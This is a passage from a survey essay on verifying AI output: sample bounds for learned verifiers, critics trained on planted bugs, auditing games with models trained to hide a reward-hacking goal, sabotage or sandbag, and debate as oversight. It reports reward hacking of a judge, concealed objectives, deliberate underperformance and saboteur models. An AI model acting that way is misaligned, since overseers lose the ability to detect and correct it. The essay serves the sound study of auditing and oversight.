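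This reply is less convincing when the producer is trying to get a bad solution accepted. A program that looks obviously safe may still contain a fault. Defenders of checking answer that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so AI systems could help by searching for faults. But confirming one fault does not rule out others, so repairing each fault as it turns up never establishes that the program is safe. If some faults were too subtle for anyone to recognize, people would also know few examples of them.

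The two sides are discussing different tasks. Wei's main examples are sudoku, contest problems and finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, all of which have solutions that are quick to check. The objection concerns properties that must hold for every input, such as security, and producers who may tailor their submissions to the checker's weaknesses. Programming belongs to both groups, because it is easy to check whether a program passes its tests but much harder to check whether it does what its users want. Training against a verifier also moves a task towards the second group, because it rewards any output that passes, including outputs that exploit the verifier's errors.

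### Verifiers learned from examples

Some tasks have neither tests nor a formal checker. One might, for instance, train another model to verify arguments in ordinary language. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples this would take.

In their setting, a solution is a series of reasoning steps. The verifier checks each step given the problem and the earlier steps, and accepts the whole series or reports the first wrong step. The learner chooses from a set $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect.

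In the simplest version, the learner sees random pieces of reasoning, each with a label that says it is correct or marks its first wrong step. It picks any verifier that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this verifier errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new reasoning from the same source, provided the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

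This is because a verifier with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and there are at most $|H|$ such verifiers. For verifiers that 1,000 bits can describe, 99% accuracy requires about 70,000 examples, as it does for learners in Pessiland.

This guarantee does not hold under repeated use. A model that learns which step the verifier rejected can change that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The final solution then no longer comes from the source of the training examples, so the error bound does not apply to it. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case where 94% of the outputs of a model trained against a language-model judge were just the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it.

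Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider verifiers that, for most problems, reject every wrong solution, wherever it comes from. This requires an expert who supplies *all* the correct solutions to each training problem. The learner makes wrong examples by following a correct solution partway, then taking a step that none of the correct solutions takes. The formula above then gives the required number of problems. The verifier may reject valid reasoning that the expert did not include.

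If a problem has too many correct solutions to list, the expert might supply just one at random. A learner can still avoid accepting wrong solutions by accepting a solution only if every candidate verifier in $H$ that is consistent with the examples accepts it. But the number of examples it needs can be proportional to $|H|$ instead of $\log |H|$.

| Each training example | What the learned verifier does | Examples needed if verifiers have 1,000 bits |
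|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with its first wrong step marked, or a label saying it is correct | Rarely errs on reasoning from the same source | about 70,000 |
| A problem with all its correct solutions | For most problems, accepts exactly these solutions | about 70,000 |
| A problem with one random correct solution | Accepts most correct solutions to most problems, and no wrong ones | on the order of $10^{301}$ in the worst case |

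Balcan and colleagues show that the worst case is unavoidable by dividing all possible solutions to a problem into $|H|$ groups, exactly one of which is wrong. If there are 1,000 groups, at least 750 have not appeared after 250 correct examples, and any of these could be the wrong one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept many solutions from these groups, and it accepts a wrong solution with probability at least about 1/3.

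Some sets of verifiers are much easier to learn. If each verifier permits a subset of $n$ rules of inference, there are $2^n$ verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $n$. All these bounds are on the number of examples, and finding a verifier that fits the examples may still take a lot of computation.

Learned verifiers therefore require solved examples again, now including labelled reasoning or complete sets of correct solutions. Learning to check can even be equivalent to learning to solve. Suppose each problem has one correct solution, and the verifier rejects any step that departs from it. A problem can then be solved by trying every option at each step until the verifier accepts one. With 20 steps and 1,000 options for each, this takes at most 20,000 checks. A verifier that judges only complete solutions doesn't show which steps are correct, so it can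 be much easier to obtain than a solver, as it is for satisfiability.

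## Finding flaws in AI work: training on planted bugs and hidden goals

Training or testing a reviewer of AI work requires examples with known flaws. People can supply these examples as long as they can find the flaws themselves. When AI systems write programs or research that experts cannot reliably assess, the only known flaws are those that someone happened to catch.

A test that includes only flaws people have found can overestimate the share of all flaws that a reviewer catches. Suppose people find half of the flaws in a system's work, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of those but only 20% of the ones people missed. The reviewer would score 90% on the test but catch only 55% of all the flaws.

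The usual way around this is planting, which means adding a flaw to sound work or training a model to have a hidden goal. As with planted formulas, the planted examples may not resemble the cases that matter. Planting also helps when natural flaws are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found few clear violations in natural records of AI agents at work, so it created synthetic ones to develop its detectors and excluded the synthetic violations from the final evaluation.

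### Critics trained on inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three tries.
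2. Language models write several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor rates the critiques, noting whether each one mentions the inserted bug and whether it invents problems.
4. A reward model, a network that predicts the contractors' overall ratings, learns from these examples.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques get higher predicted ratings.

Knowing the bug makes the third step easier. When contractors had a description of a specific bug, they agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs.

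The natural bugs in the tests were ones that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's answers, so neither test set contained natural bugs that people miss. The natural bugs were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier to spot, as one would expect of bugs already found.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. A version of CriticGPT without a final search step was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted ones. But ChatGPT had also received more training, and the critic found more natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT with similar training. Training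 on inserted bugs therefore helped with natural ones, though less than would be expected from the scores on inserted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference may be partly because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

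Critiques made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to harder problems. The contractors saw two programs for a difficult contest problem, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct program, while the critic got only one attempt to find the bug in the wrong one.

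### Bugs that arise by accident

Planted bugs can be unrealistic in obvious ways. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs that GPT-4 had inserted for an earlier benchmark. Some came with a comment that pointed to the bug, and one was in text that read "bug introduction". A model trained on such examples could learn to look for these labels.

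*BugPilot* (2025) gets more natural bugs by having an AI agent add a feature to an existing program and keeping the result if it breaks tests that the program used to pass. The agent introduces these bugs by accident, but the failed tests still show that they exist. They were more efficient training data than deliberate bugs, at least for agents that repair software. The method finds only bugs that existing tests can detect, so it still depends on a checker.

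Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured how much testing with planted bugs overstates reviewers' ability. Twelve language models reviewed 42 hardware designs without running them. Each design had one version with a bug that a language model had made by accident and another with a bug planted by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, whereas an accidental bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

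False alarms were a bigger problem than missed bugs. Across all 114 designs, the reviewers missed 4% of the faulty versions but rejected 24% of the correct ones. If one design in ten were faulty, only about 31% of the designs they rejected would have a bug. Planting more realistic bugs would not reveal this problem, because false alarms occur on correct designs.

In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, says that OpenAI now uses an AI reviewer on all of its internal code changes. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, and using it on real work revealed complications that fixed benchmarks had missed. The reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs both the reviewer and the developers overlook.

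### A model with a hidden goal

A model's goals can also be flawed, and this may not be visible in any single answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors, and to keep this secret. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the training and repeat it with a simpler method on a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

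The original model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores for chocolate in recipes or for needless decimal places. Further training taught it to act on most of these biases and to hide its goal when questioned. The replica also exploited the five biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

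Marks and colleagues then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data all discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The training data may also have made the task unusually easy, because it included documents that described the biases outright. Such documents might not exist for a goal that arose by accident.

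The replica shows how much can depend on the details of planting. Two prompting tricks extracted information about the biases from the original model, in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but neither worked on the replica.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) solved the same game in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many such agents, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic cautions that it used this game to develop the agents as well as to test them, and that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

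Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used a game to test a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because evidence from individual conversations got lost among about 2,100 transcripts. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is weak evidence about models that try to avoid detection.

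*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested a harder case, in which some of ten models deliberately performed below their ability. The auditing team could not identify these models from their answers alone. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the audit.

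### Collections of planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing auditing methods on a wider range of cases. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

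An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool used another model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58%.

The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the rate on the easiest kind from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about four points on the hardest. Since nobody knows which kind most resembles future AI systems, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing methods on many kinds of model.

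The labels can be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their stated behaviour in more than half of the relevant situations and clearly more often than an untrained model. The other six may still have the behaviour in a weaker form, but an auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of them may be less wrong than the score implies.

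Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. To separate the strength of a quirk from the way it was planted, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained "student" models to imitate these models' outputs.

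They then applied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An investigator using these oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in students. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers worked them into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise naturally. The researchers conclude that current test models are doubtful stand-ins for real ones. They tested only models with about a billion parameters, so larger models with more serious flaws might give different results.

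One reason for these differences is that planting can leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects and found signs of the subject in the changes to each model's internal activity. An auditor who relies on such signs is like a solver that uses the majority vote on planted formulas. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes a test for one kind of trace, in which a classifier tries to distinguish the planted model's reasoning on mathematics problems from the original model's. The planted model passes if the classifier is right only 50% of the time.

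### How well planted flaws predict natural ones

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, since it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

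The researchers collected many such behaviours and edits, then asked a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to three tools, including activation oracles, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped investigators find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so a tool that detects it adds little information.

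This is good evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours carries over. It does not measure how much performance drops, because the task also changed. Investigators in the auditing games had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the predictor here already knew the behaviour and had to judge what caused it.

*DataTrace* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. It measured how often three models' first guesses correctly identified the root cause of a fault in a data-processing system.

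| Model | Planted faults (258 tests) | Natural faults (10 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The three models rank in the same order on planted and natural faults, even though the two sets had no fault categories in common. In the terms used for training data, $\delta$ was 1, so the general bound does not constrain how scores on the two sets are related. But the agreement could easily be luck, since three models can be ranked in only six ways.

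The natural faults were also easier than the planted ones for the two stronger models, while in Mahmud's study natural bugs were harder. No standard correction can therefore convert a score on planted flaws into a score on natural ones. A few natural examples might help in training, as 300 forward examples did for barrier functions, but the test would need a separate set, and both sets would favour flaws that people can find.

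### Learning from easier tasks

Another approach, known as easy-to-hard generalization, is to train a reviewer on tasks that people can label and hope that its skill carries over to harder ones. In the related weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from the imperfect guidance of a weaker one.

*Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics in two stages. A critic first learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to write comments that help another model improve its answers. The method needs no stronger model as a teacher, but it assumes that someone can check the answers to the training tasks. The trained critics did well on tasks they had not seen in training. Those tasks are not necessarily harder than the training tasks, so the result supports easy-to-hard generalization only indirectly.

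In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. A critique becomes training data only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. This filter compensates for the critic's weakness by removing misleading critiques, but it requires a way to recognize correct answers.

Training a reviewer on easy examples also does not determine how it will judge hard ones. It might learn to approve work that is correct, or work that people would judge to be correct. If people label all the easy examples correctly, both rules fit the training data perfectly. They differ only on work that people misjudge, which is where the reviewer is most needed.

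### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, who needs to follow only a small part of the argument. Suppose one system states the sum of a million numbers, and the other disagrees. The first must then state the sum of each half of the list, and the second picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, only one number is left, which the judge can look up. If the original sum was wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong in every round, so an opponent that can add will always expose the error. The judge checks about 20 additions instead of a million.

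*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate in training, where one model proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and a weaker model judges the debate and sets the reward. The study found that debate helps the weaker model reward the stronger ones. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. In all four games, success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

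Debate requires no solved examples of the hard task, but it assumes that the judge can recognize an error once someone points it out and that the opponent can find it. The second assumption can fail even when both debaters are equally capable. Suppose one debater bases its case on the claim that a certain 2,048-bit number has exactly two prime factors, when it has three large ones. Listing the three factors would refute the claim immediately, but the opponent would first have to factor the number.
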